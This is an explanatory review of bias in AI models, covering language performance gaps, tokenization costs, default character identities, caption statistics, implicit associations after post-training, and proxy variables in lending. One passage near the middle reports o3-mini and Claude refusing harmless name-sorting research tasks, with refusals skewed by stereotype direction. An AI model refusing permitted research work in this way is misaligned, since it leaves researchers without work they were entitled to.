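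A model's poor skills in a language also affect what it can do for its users. Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *LoWAgent*, built six working websites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal, each in five languages. They asked eight models to carry out the same tasks in every language. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed, for five of the eight.

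| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 28.2 | 6.4 |

Some failures would be easy to miss. In one Bengali shopping task, the model found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter, and so chose an item outside the price limit. It had completed the same task in English. The sites shared their code and data across languages, so differences in layout or stock cannot explain the gaps, although awkward translations might explain a little.

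### How tokens add to the cost

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers typically build the tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common English words end up as one token each, while words in a rarely seen script remain split into pieces, and a single character can take several tokens. This procedure shortens common text the most, so it works less well for small languages, for much the same reason that training does.

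Companies usually charge by the token, and they limit how many tokens a model can take in at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that teaching material in Bengali needed 1.56 times as many GPT-4o tokens as the same material in English. A limit of 128,000 tokens therefore holds only as much Bengali material as 82,000 tokens would in English. With the Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenizers, Bengali needed up to 4.5 times as many tokens as English.

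The computation required can grow faster than the number of tokens, because models compare tokens with one another. In *Removable and Irreducible*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) found that one widely used type of tokenizer needed up to 8.9 times as many tokens for Indian scripts as for English. That implies up to 79 times as much work for the comparison step.

Few of these extra tokens are due to the languages themselves. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru estimate that the information in the translated sentences differed by less than 6% between languages. A tokenizer trained on 1,012 sentences in the right script removed a median of 64% of the excess tokens. Developers' choices also matter. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can take about six times as many tokens with one company's tokenizer as with another's. It may also be possible to reduce the excess in a model that has already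 been trained. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added new tokens for 12 languages, and a small Llama model's internal state after processing the shortened text was often similar to its state after processing the original.

Splitting words can also cause errors, because the model has to assemble meaning from fragments it has rarely seen together. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with the number of tokens per word in 16 African languages. Each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of up to 18.5 percentage points. But the link was statistically significant in only about half of the tests, and languages whose words are split into more tokens also tend to have less training data. Better tokenizers would certainly reduce costs, but the evidence that they would raise accuracy is weaker.

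### Who appears when nobody asks

When a prompt doesn't specify a character's identity, the model also supplies one. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five models widely used in 2023, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0. The prompts described an American in an everyday situation, such as a student who excels in science or a doctor working overtime, without mentioning race, gender or sexuality.

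The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names, using the self-reported race of 27 million registered voters in Florida. They divided each name among racial groups, so a character called John counted as 88% white. White characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and type of story, while white people make up 59.3% of the US population. No other racial group exceeded 13.2% of characters. Non-binary characters made up less than 0.5% in every model except ChatGPT 3.5, and fewer than 3% of romantic couples were anything other than a man and a woman.

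Other prompts added a second, less powerful character, such as a struggling student helped by a star student. Minority names then became much more common, but mostly in the weaker role. In the school stories, Maria was the star 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times, whereas Sarah was the star 10,925 times and the struggling student 5,939 times. In one story, Maria, a native Spanish speaker who has just moved from Mexico, is struggling in Spanish class, so John tutors her.

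Shieh and colleagues measure this with a "subordination ratio", a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. For Latino male students in Claude 2.0's stories, the ratio reached 1,308.6, mainly because the model almost never gave them the stronger role, so the divisor was close to zero. Average error can explain why few minority characters appear, but not why they appear so much more often as characters who need help.

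In newer tests, the default person varies with the model and the request. *The Personality Trap* (2026) asked models to invent people based on answers to a personality test. Two Llama models described 99% to 100% of these people as white, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 35% as Asian and GPT-4o described 29% as non-binary.

Changing the wording of a prompt can change which gender an image generator draws by default. Balestri found that GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone". Gemini drew more women than men whichever wording he used. Classification software identified none of the 1,600 people Gemini drew as Black or Asian.

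In the worker profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, white workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points compared with US labour statistics and Black workers by 9, while Asian workers were over-represented by 12. This pattern doesn't fit a simple preference for the majority. Part of the white shortfall arises because the official figures can count one worker as both Hispanic and white, whereas the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their characters. The prompts also asked for each worker's ethnicity, which may have led the models to vary it more than they would in a story.

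Models also have a default age for characters. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B for stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. In the 198 stories whose prompts gave no age, the main character's median age was 30. Only 6% were between 40 and 59. Fifteen were 60 or older, all in Gemini's stories. Another model estimated most of the ages from clues such as career stage, but the median was also 30 in the stories that stated an age. People in their forties and fifties are a large and well-documented group, so a shortage of data about them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

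### Where more data and larger models have helped

The gap in translation scores between languages has narrowed. Burkert and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Across these releases, the average score for the ten languages with the weakest coverage rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores for the best-covered languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had less room to improve.

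This progress is uneven. In a similar test, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 for well-covered languages and 79.4 for poorly covered ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 for the poorly covered languages. In the website tasks, the gap between Hindi, Bengali and Urdu scores and English scores was larger for GPT-6 Luna than for the older GPT-5.6 Luna, though this was not true of Amharic. Models that work through a problem before answering seem to do better. In *The Token Tax*, two of these models scored 15 and 23 points lower in African languages than in English, while the other models scored 25 to 40 points lower.

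The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Maltese has one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl among the languages in the M-GATE test, but it scores about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest that this is because the European Union, where Maltese is an official language, produces carefully translated documents. A modest collection of good translations may therefore help a model more than many web pages.

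Models can also apply what they learn in one language to another, but this transfer has not made up for a lack of data. Among the ten Indo-European languages in the M-GATE test, from German to Assamese, scores followed the amount of web text as closely as they did overall, even though related languages ought to help each other most. Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but use different scripts, and seven of the eight models that Monjur and colleagues tested completed fewer tasks in Urdu than in Hindi. This suggests that some of what models learn in one script doesn't carry over to the other, although the two languages also differ in formal vocabulary.

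Average scores can hide these remaining gaps. A model can raise its overall score by improving in French but not in Fijian. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of earlier research, argues that common ways of testing models obscure their failures on rare material.

There is less evidence that newer models have a more varied default person. In images from the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested, the share of people whom software classified as white rose from 56.7% to 57.1%, then 60.7%, then 62.0%.

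## How prejudice in source material becomes association in a model

Training data can link a group of people with a trait for four reasons. The most obvious is open prejudice, such as a forum post claiming that women are bad at managing people. The second is habits of description that writers don't notice. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites research finding that people in universities and industry are more likely to use childish terms such as "girls" for women than similar terms for men. The third is real inequality that the data records accurately. For example, a hospital web page that shows mostly male surgeons may be correct. The fourth is that people write about what seems worth reporting. A newspaper covers the burglaries in a district but not the evenings when nothing happened, so its archive links the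 district with crime even if every article is true.

Pretraining treats all four alike. Its measure of error depends only on how well the model predicted the text, so an insult counts the same as a line from a staff list. The model learns to recognise kinds of text, so it can continue a rant in the style of a rant. But the data doesn't mark any link as true, unfair or exaggerated by editors. When a prompt doesn't suggest a particular kind of text, the model's prediction blends all the kinds.

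Even an accurate association can cause errors when a model applies it to an individual. For example, most nurses are women, so a model may mistake a male nurse for a doctor.

### Association as a count

A common measure of how strongly two things go together is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a group $i$ and a topic $t$, it compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance:

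$$\text{PMI}(i,t) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

In a set of captions, $P(i,t)$ is the share that feature both the group and the topic, while $P(i)$ and $P(t)$ are the shares that feature each one. PMI is zero if the two are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than chance would suggest, and negative if they do so less often. Suppose there are 1,000 captions, each about one person:

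| | Mentions a kitchen | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35 | 365 | 400 |
| Men | 15 | 585 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

By chance, 40% × 5% = 2% of the captions, or 20, would feature both a woman and a kitchen. In fact 35 do, which is 1.75 times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 1.75, or 0.81. Men appear in 15 kitchen captions, compared with 30 expected by chance, so their PMI is −1. The PMI for women would be the same whether those 35 captions came from sexist jokes, staff photographs from a canteen, or advertisements whose makers never thought about gender.

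Doubling the captions about women by adding more of the same kind would not remove their association with kitchens, because 8.75% would still mention a kitchen, compared with 2.5% of captions about men. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is also unreliable for groups that rarely appear. If the collection had two extra captions about non-binary people and one happened to mention a kitchen, that single caption would make the pairing about ten times as common as chance would suggest.

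Training pushes models towards the word statistics of their source material, though they don't store these as a table, because when one word appears, the words that often accompany it are good guesses. Models represent words as lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists, so links can be indirect. If "apron" often appears with "kitchen" and also with women, a model may connect women with kitchens even when few captions mention both.

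Researchers first tested for such links in word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues tested embeddings with word lists from psychology, mostly from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can and tend to be quicker when the pairings fit a stereotype. As Lee and Lai (2025) recount in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, the embeddings reproduced the human pattern. The same kind of learning that linked flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, which is harmless, also produced the harmful links between men's names and career words and between women's names and family words.

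### People and captions in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured such links in a dataset of about 400 million captioned web images, an earlier and smaller relative of the one used to train Stable Diffusion. They used software to draw a box around every person it detected, then dropped boxes too small to judge, leaving 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. They then trained classifiers to label each person's apparent gender and race, using examples on which several other models had agreed.

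Men appeared in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%, and the rest were unclear or mixed. White people appeared in about 28%, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next-largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race in more than half of the boxes.

The researchers next searched for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of those images with its usual share. Men's share was 57% higher than usual. The differences by race were larger:

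| Apparent race or ethnicity | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

An increase of 206% means that Middle Eastern people's share was just over three times its usual level, a PMI of about 1.6. These figures don't measure how much prejudice the captions contain. A word search would pick up victims, police officers and actors in crime films as well as suspects. It could also pick up an accurate news photograph from a war zone, which is online because editors consider wars newsworthy. A model trained on these images learns from the pairing in every case.

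Other themes besides crime were also skewed. Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person in words, then used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the topics most typical of each group. These included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets and food for Southeast Asian people. The topics for white people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which could apply to anyone. This suggests that white people are the default in this data, and that other groups appear mainly when a picture concerns something specific to them. However, the model that wrote the descriptions may have added its own associations.

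All these labels describe how people look to software, not how they identify. The gender labels allow only for men and women, apart from unclear and mixed cases. When two people labelled 648 of the images by hand, they agreed with each other about race only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier (0.65 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People disagreed most over groups such as white, Latino and Middle Eastern, so the exact figure for Middle Eastern people is uncertain.

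### From the captions to the models

Girrbach and colleagues could then test how closely models follow these counts. They used thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". Most came from *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), which had examined the same words in image searches. For each word that was common enough, they found the captions containing it and calculated the share of their pictures that showed women, excluding those that showed both sexes.

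They compared these shares with the behaviour of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. For a word $c$, a set of pictures of women $F$ and a set of pictures of men $M$, CLIP's bias is

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F} \cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M} \cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M} \cos(w,c)}$$

where $\cos$ measures how similar CLIP's numbers for a picture are to its numbers for the word. The score is positive if the word fits pictures of women better, and dividing by the standard deviation puts all the words on a common scale. The formula is adapted from the word-embedding tests. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, the researchers simply generated up to 100 usable pictures per word and counted the women.

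A linear fit based on the captions explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's scores, depending on the test images, and 63% and 64% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as co-occurrence predicting 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias.

The 60% to 70% figure describes how well the captions predict which words lean towards men and which towards women. It doesn't show that balanced captions would remove that share of the bias. If a model made every occupation ten points more male than its data, the line would fit just as well, so this test can't rule out an overall shift.

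Several things could explain the remaining 30% to 40%. One is indirect links, which the test missed because it counted only captions that contained the word itself. Training methods may also strengthen some patterns in the data and weaken others, and some of the remainder must be noise from mislabelled pictures. The shape of the relationship explains little, since allowing a curved line improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. For Stable Diffusion, the labelled data may also differ from the training data, because developers trained those versions on parts of a larger LAION dataset, which Girrbach and colleagues expect to be similar but did not label.

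The researchers tried the same test for race and got no clear result, because too few captions paired any given word with people who are not white. The two extra captions in the kitchen example present the same problem. Under-representation therefore also makes it harder to find out what a model has learned about a group.

### Women who appear younger than they are

Most stereotypes are hard to check against facts, but those about age are an exception. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appeared younger than men in every source, including Google Images, Wikipedia and YouTube. But US census figures since 2009 show no clear difference in age between working women and working men. In production and service work, women were older than men in each census year the researchers examined, yet the men looked older in Google's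 images.

The researchers knew people's real ages for some of the pictures. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. The age gap in these pictures was therefore real, and the data accurately records whom the entertainment industry employs and photographs. It becomes misleading when a model generalizes from it to women as a whole.

Text has the same slant. In GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, the more strongly a category of people was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age. The correlation was 0.87 across 3,495 categories, from interns to chairmen of the board. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

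Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether this affects what models write by having GPT-4o mini produce 34,560 CVs in June 2024 for applicants with typically male or female names. The male and female names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women on these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupations and had 0.9 years less experience. The model then scored the CVs out of 100. Older men got the highest scores, but young men scored below young women. Each extra year of age raised a man's score only about 0.04 points more than a woman's.

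Online pictures can also pass the association between women and youth back to people. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for a picture of someone in a given occupation, then estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Those who chose a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who chose a picture of a man. People who write web pages see the same search results, so some of what they absorb may end up in later training data.

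### What post-training removes and what it leaves

Post-training has removed much of the open prejudice from models' answers. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, for example, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions from the BBQ test, such as which of two people was lazy, without enough information to decide. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell. It also mostly rejects openly sexist statements.

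Bai and colleagues then tested models indirectly by giving them a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and asking them to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype plus the share of Ben's that do, minus 1. It is 1 if every choice fits the stereotype and 0 if there is no pattern. Across eight post-trained models, the average results fit 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

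A likely explanation is that post-training targets answers that people can recognise as prejudiced. Raters can easily mark down an answer agreeing that women are bad managers (though raters have prejudices too), but they are less likely to object to a list that pairs Ben with "office", which looks harmless on its own. Developers also have reasons not to erase every trace of a stereotype. Bai and colleagues point out that a model without any information about stereotypes couldn't detect them in someone else's writing.

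Post-training can even strengthen an association. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When they asked it directly whether it agreed with negative statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or unpleasant things, its agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked it to pair words, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random answers would be stereotyped 50% of the time.

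The rise may have more to do with how the model reads "black" and "white" as colours than with how it treats people. Adding a word that marked the two as colours barely changed the result (93.6%), whereas using typically Black and white first names lowered it to 38.5%, below chance. Measurements inside a smaller Llama model also suggested that, after post-training, it treated the two words in these lists as colours. Sun and colleagues think this is why it didn't apply what it had learned about avoiding racism. In support of this, making the smaller model's internal state more like its state when reading about race cut stereotyped answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. If the model read the words as colours, the 91.4% is weak evidence about how it treats Black people.

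Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-pairing test on 15 stereotypes, with and without this reasoning.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
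| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. For Claude, only a setting changed. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). Reasoning didn't weaken those associations. This suggests that reasoning helps some models detect when a question touches on a sensitive subject, but doesn't remove associations learned from co-occurrence.

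To look for the associations in models' reasoning, Lee and Lai instructed five models to sort names either with the stereotype (men with career, women with family) or against it, and counted the tokens each model generated before answering. On average, o3-mini used 53% more tokens to sort against the association. DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models also used more in most of the ten tests. In most tests of race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens to sort with the association, and its reasoning often mentioned that the task resembled the Implicit Association Test.

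Extra tokens don't harm anyone directly. All five models also used more of them to pair flowers with unpleasant words, so the test seems to detect unfamiliar pairings in general, including ones unrelated to prejudice. The refusals matter more, because a user would notice them. The companies behind o3-mini and Claude had both trained their models to be cautious about race, with nearly opposite results. Of the tasks o3-mini refused, 85% went against the usual association, such as putting typically African American names with pleasant words, while 84% of the tasks Claude refused followed the association.

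### Stereotypes in stories in ten languages

A test based on ordinary writing is more informative than one based on word lists, which are an artificial task. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the AI security company Giskard, collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as a high income. Other models then extracted 19 attributes of the character from the stories, including religion, job and education.

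The researchers measured each association by its lift, the ratio inside the PMI formula. If 3% of high-income characters are Jewish but only 1% of all characters are, the lift is 3. They kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the UK judged whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and 15% counted as harmful.

All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones such as making older characters retired. Every model linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations despite scoring 99.7% on BBQ, which tests whether a model avoids a stereotype when a question invites one. The associations found here appear only across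 many stories, since one Jewish banker in one story is unremarkable.

Lift doesn't measure how common a pattern is. In the example above, 97% of the high-income characters are not Jewish, so someone who read only a few stories would probably not notice the pattern. The effect would come from millions of users receiving stories with the same slant.

The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages spoken in developing countries. Le Jeune and colleagues think that models pick up the stereotypes in each language's own texts. A developer who tests only in English could therefore miss many of these stereotypes. The study's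 raters could also have missed many, since about 90% were white and all lived in the UK, where some stereotypes from elsewhere are unfamiliar.

Telling models to avoid stereotypical portrayals reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. The models' ratings broadly agreed with those of the human panel, but the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about education, employment and income, which were among the areas where they produced the most stereotypes. Having models check their own stories may therefore not help much in these areas.

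### Do associations predict decisions?

Critics of association tests object that a model's links between words may not affect what it does. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared word associations with behavior across hundreds of trained models in 2021 and found no reliable correlation. The 2026 paper's title states a similar conclusion about associations with social status. If the critics are right, a developer could lower a model's association score without making its decisions fairer, or reject a model because of its score when its decisions are fine.

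Later work is divided on how closely a model's associations are linked to its behaviour. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that much of the early evidence came from word embeddings and from tasks unlike the decisions that people now give to language models. Some studies that trained a model further for a task found weak links, while some that only prompted the model found stronger ones. Early studies may also have missed a link because they measured associations in one way and behaviour in another. According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), biases in pretrained models can carry over to later tasks when the same measure is used for both. *RPAM* (2026) proposes an association measure designed to predict what models write, and tests it on older models such as GPT-2.

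Bai and colleagues report the strongest result in favour. They had GPT-4 complete a word-pairing test and then make a related choice, such as whether Ben or Julia should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by about 2.7. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the model would make a stereotyped choice about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

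Both tasks were in the same prompt, however, so the first answer could have influenced the second. The choices also closely matched the word lists, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them less like real decisions. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time, and it approved of a female student studying science 91% of the time. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who asks whether each applicant is qualified.

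The objection is weaker for stories and generated CVs, because the association is part of what the user receives. When a model is used to make decisions about people, a high association score is a reason to test those decisions directly, for example by changing only an applicant's name or dialect.

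## What makes a variable a proxy for a group

A lender can delete race from its data so that its model will ignore it, and the model can still make much the same decisions. Suppose a segregated town has two postcodes, North and South, each with 1,000 past borrowers. In North, 900 are white and 100 are Black. In South, 100 are white and 900 are Black. Because of differences in income and wealth, 90% of white borrowers repaid their loans, compared with 80% of Black borrowers.

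With race as an input, a model predicts repayment rates of 90% for white applicants and 80% for Black applicants. With only the postcode, it predicts 89% for North and 81% for South, so most of the gap remains. If the lender approves only applicants with a predicted rate of at least 85%, and new applicants resemble the past borrowers, using race would lead it to turn down every Black applicant. Using the postcode, it would turn down everyone from South, which is 90% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white ones.

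Deleting the postcode too may not help for long. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, calls this "the Proxy Problem" and argues that no filter on the inputs can solve it, because a learning algorithm will rely on whatever else correlates with race. Removing every input that correlates with race would make the predictions less accurate, since those inputs also carry information about income. The problem can also arise without modern machine learning. Johnson recounts a 1988 finding that a London medical school's screening program, written to imitate staff decisions, unfairly rejected women and applicants with names that didn't sound European.

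Removing information about race is even harder with a language model. A loan database at least has a column for race, but in a prompt the same information is spread across names, places, spelling and grammar.

### Proxy capacity

A feature's proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could recover a protected attribute from it. For a person with the value $x$ of some feature, the quantity of interest is $P(G \mid x)$, the probability that the person belongs to group $G$. Bayes' rule gives it most simply in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

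$$\frac{P(G \mid x)}{1 - P(G \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid G)}{P(x \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{1 - P(G)}$$

The first fraction on the right, called the Bayes factor, is how many times as common the feature is inside the group as outside it. The second is the odds of group membership before anyone looks at the feature.

Suppose a group makes up 13% of a service's users, and a cue is five times as common among its members as among other users. Before the cue is considered, the odds that a user belongs to the group are 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15. The cue multiplies those odds by five, to 0.75, a probability of 43%. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the odds to 3.7, a probability of 79%.

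Counting people gives the same answer. The table uses a hypothetical 10,000 users and two cues, each found in half of the group's members and a tenth of other people.

| What is known about a user | Group members | Others | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,300 | 8,700 | 13% |
| Has the first cue | 650 | 870 | 43% |
| Has both cues | 325 | 87 | 79% |
| Has neither cue | 325 | 7,047 | 4% |

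It takes two cues to make it more likely than not that the user is a member of the group. A third cue of the same strength would raise the probability to 95%.

The calculation requires that, among members and among non-members, having one cue doesn't make the other more likely. Real cues often overlap. If everyone with the first cue also had the second, finding the second would leave the probability at 43%. But even a short message can contain many cues, so a few individually weak ones may be enough.

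Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, call a single feature that reveals group membership a simple proxy, and a set of features that reveals it in combination a complex proxy. Their example of a complex proxy is a boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. Many years later, having attended the school reveals little about a person's sex, and so does being old enough to have left school before that year, but anyone who meets both conditions is a man. A developer who checked each feature separately would miss the proxy.

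Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use. Software can often predict skin colour from a photograph of a face, but not every program that processes faces uses that information to anyone's disadvantage. To test for use, an auditor can change the feature and see whether the model's output changes.

Even this test depends on what the auditor holds constant. A model that scores CVs for a programming job might give great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the subject on a CV would hardly affect the score. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so an applicant who had chosen a different subject would also have a different amount of experience, and therefore a different score. Researchers disagree about whether this indirect effect counts as proxy use.

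### Why average correlations miss some proxies

American lenders already screen their inputs for proxies, but they have no common standard. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites research by Black and colleagues, who found that lenders often combine personal judgement with improvised statistics and sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. A typical statistic is the correlation between a feature and group membership.

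Correlation measures whether membership rises or falls steadily across a feature's whole range. If nearly all the members are in a narrow band in the middle, there is no overall rise or fall to detect, yet anyone in that band is easy to identify. A flexible model can learn to treat the band differently. Sharma's test therefore looks for the most revealing part of the range:

1. Divide the feature's values into regions, such as ten with equal numbers of people. For a feature with categories, each category is a region.
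2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region.
3. Take the highest share.
4. Call the feature a proxy if that share reaches a threshold.

The highest share depends on the size of the regions. It equals the group's share of the population if one region covers everybody, and it is always 100% if each region contains one person. Small regions can also have high shares by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval.

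Sharma compared the test with five standard measures on 10,000 invented records, in which the group made up 20% of people. When membership rose steadily with the feature, the highest share was 81% and the correlation was 0.57, so both measures detected the proxy. When the members were concentrated in one range of the feature's values, the highest share was 78%, but the correlation was only 0.02.

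Real data shows a similar problem. Weerts and colleagues used mutual information to examine a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Their version of the measure runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 as a proxy for sex, even though virtually everyone listed as "husband" was male and virtually everyone listed as "wife" was female. The other categories include both sexes, which lowered the average.

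In Sharma's value-by-value analysis of the same data, "United States" as a country of origin had higher mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did. This is probably because mutual information counts evidence against membership as well as evidence for it, and gives more weight to common values. Sharma's test identified China, India and Vietnam instead.

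### Thresholds for rare and common groups

A 95% threshold for every group would make proxies for small groups very hard to detect. For a group that is half the population, the odds of membership start at 1, so a region reaches 95% if its values are 19 times as common among members as among others. For a group that is 3% of the population, the values would have to be about 614 times as common.

Sharma instead fixes the Bayes factor, $B$, and calculates a separate threshold for each group. If $\pi$ is the group's share of the population, the threshold is

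$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

| Group's share of the population | Evidence needed to reach 95% | Threshold when the evidence is fixed at 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 to 1 | 37% |
| 13% | 127 to 1 | 74% |
| 50% | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 to 1 | 99% |

For the group in the earlier example, which makes up 13% of users, the threshold is 74%. Each cue alone gives a 43% probability that a user belongs to the group, so both would pass as harmless. Together they give 79%, but the test would miss this because it examines one feature at a time. Sharma acknowledges the gap and suggests that lenders also compare outcomes between groups.

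The mathematics doesn't determine the value of $B$. Sharma uses 19 in some experiments and 3 in another, and leaves the choice to each organisation. One suggestion is to use as reference points features that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores. This would make the test consistent with current practice, but it can't show whether that practice is fair.

Lenders also rarely know their applicants' race. They usually estimate it from surnames and addresses, which can understate a group's share of a region. If the estimated probability of belonging to the group averages 90% for members and 10% for everyone else, a region where 95% of people are members will appear to have only 86%. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold. The correction fails if the feature being tested also went into the estimate, so a lender that estimates race from addresses can't use it to test postcodes,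 the best-known proxy.

### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Some proxies also have legitimate uses. The length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment, but a very long one reveals that the person is old. A lender could cap the figure at, say, 15 years, which would hide the oldest applicants' ages and still separate newcomers from experienced borrowers.

Sharma's adjuster generalises this idea. A small model looks at a person's other features and calculates a correction, which the software adds to the revealing one. During training, the adjuster tries to minimise

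$$\text{highest group share in any region} + \lambda \times \text{size of the corrections}$$

The second term keeps the corrections small, so the feature keeps most of its useful information. A lower $\lambda$ hides the group better but loses more of that information. The adjuster needs data on group membership only during training.

Sharma tried this on 2018 California census data by predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. People in the census category "some other race" made up about 12% of the data but 29% of people without a high-school diploma, so education counted as a proxy for that category with $B$ set at 3, though it would not have at 19. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. At a middle setting, one version of the adjuster cut the highest share from 29% to 16% and kept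 about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Adding enough random noise to cut the share to 20% lost all of that accuracy.

The benefit of adjustment is small here because education added only about 0.01 to the AUC. Adjustment can also give two people with the same education different values, since the correction depends on their other features. This would be hard to explain to a rejected applicant, and accuracy figures don't capture it. The correction works partly because those other features jointly carry information about group membership. Sharma says it is not settled whether the law permits this use of demographic data.

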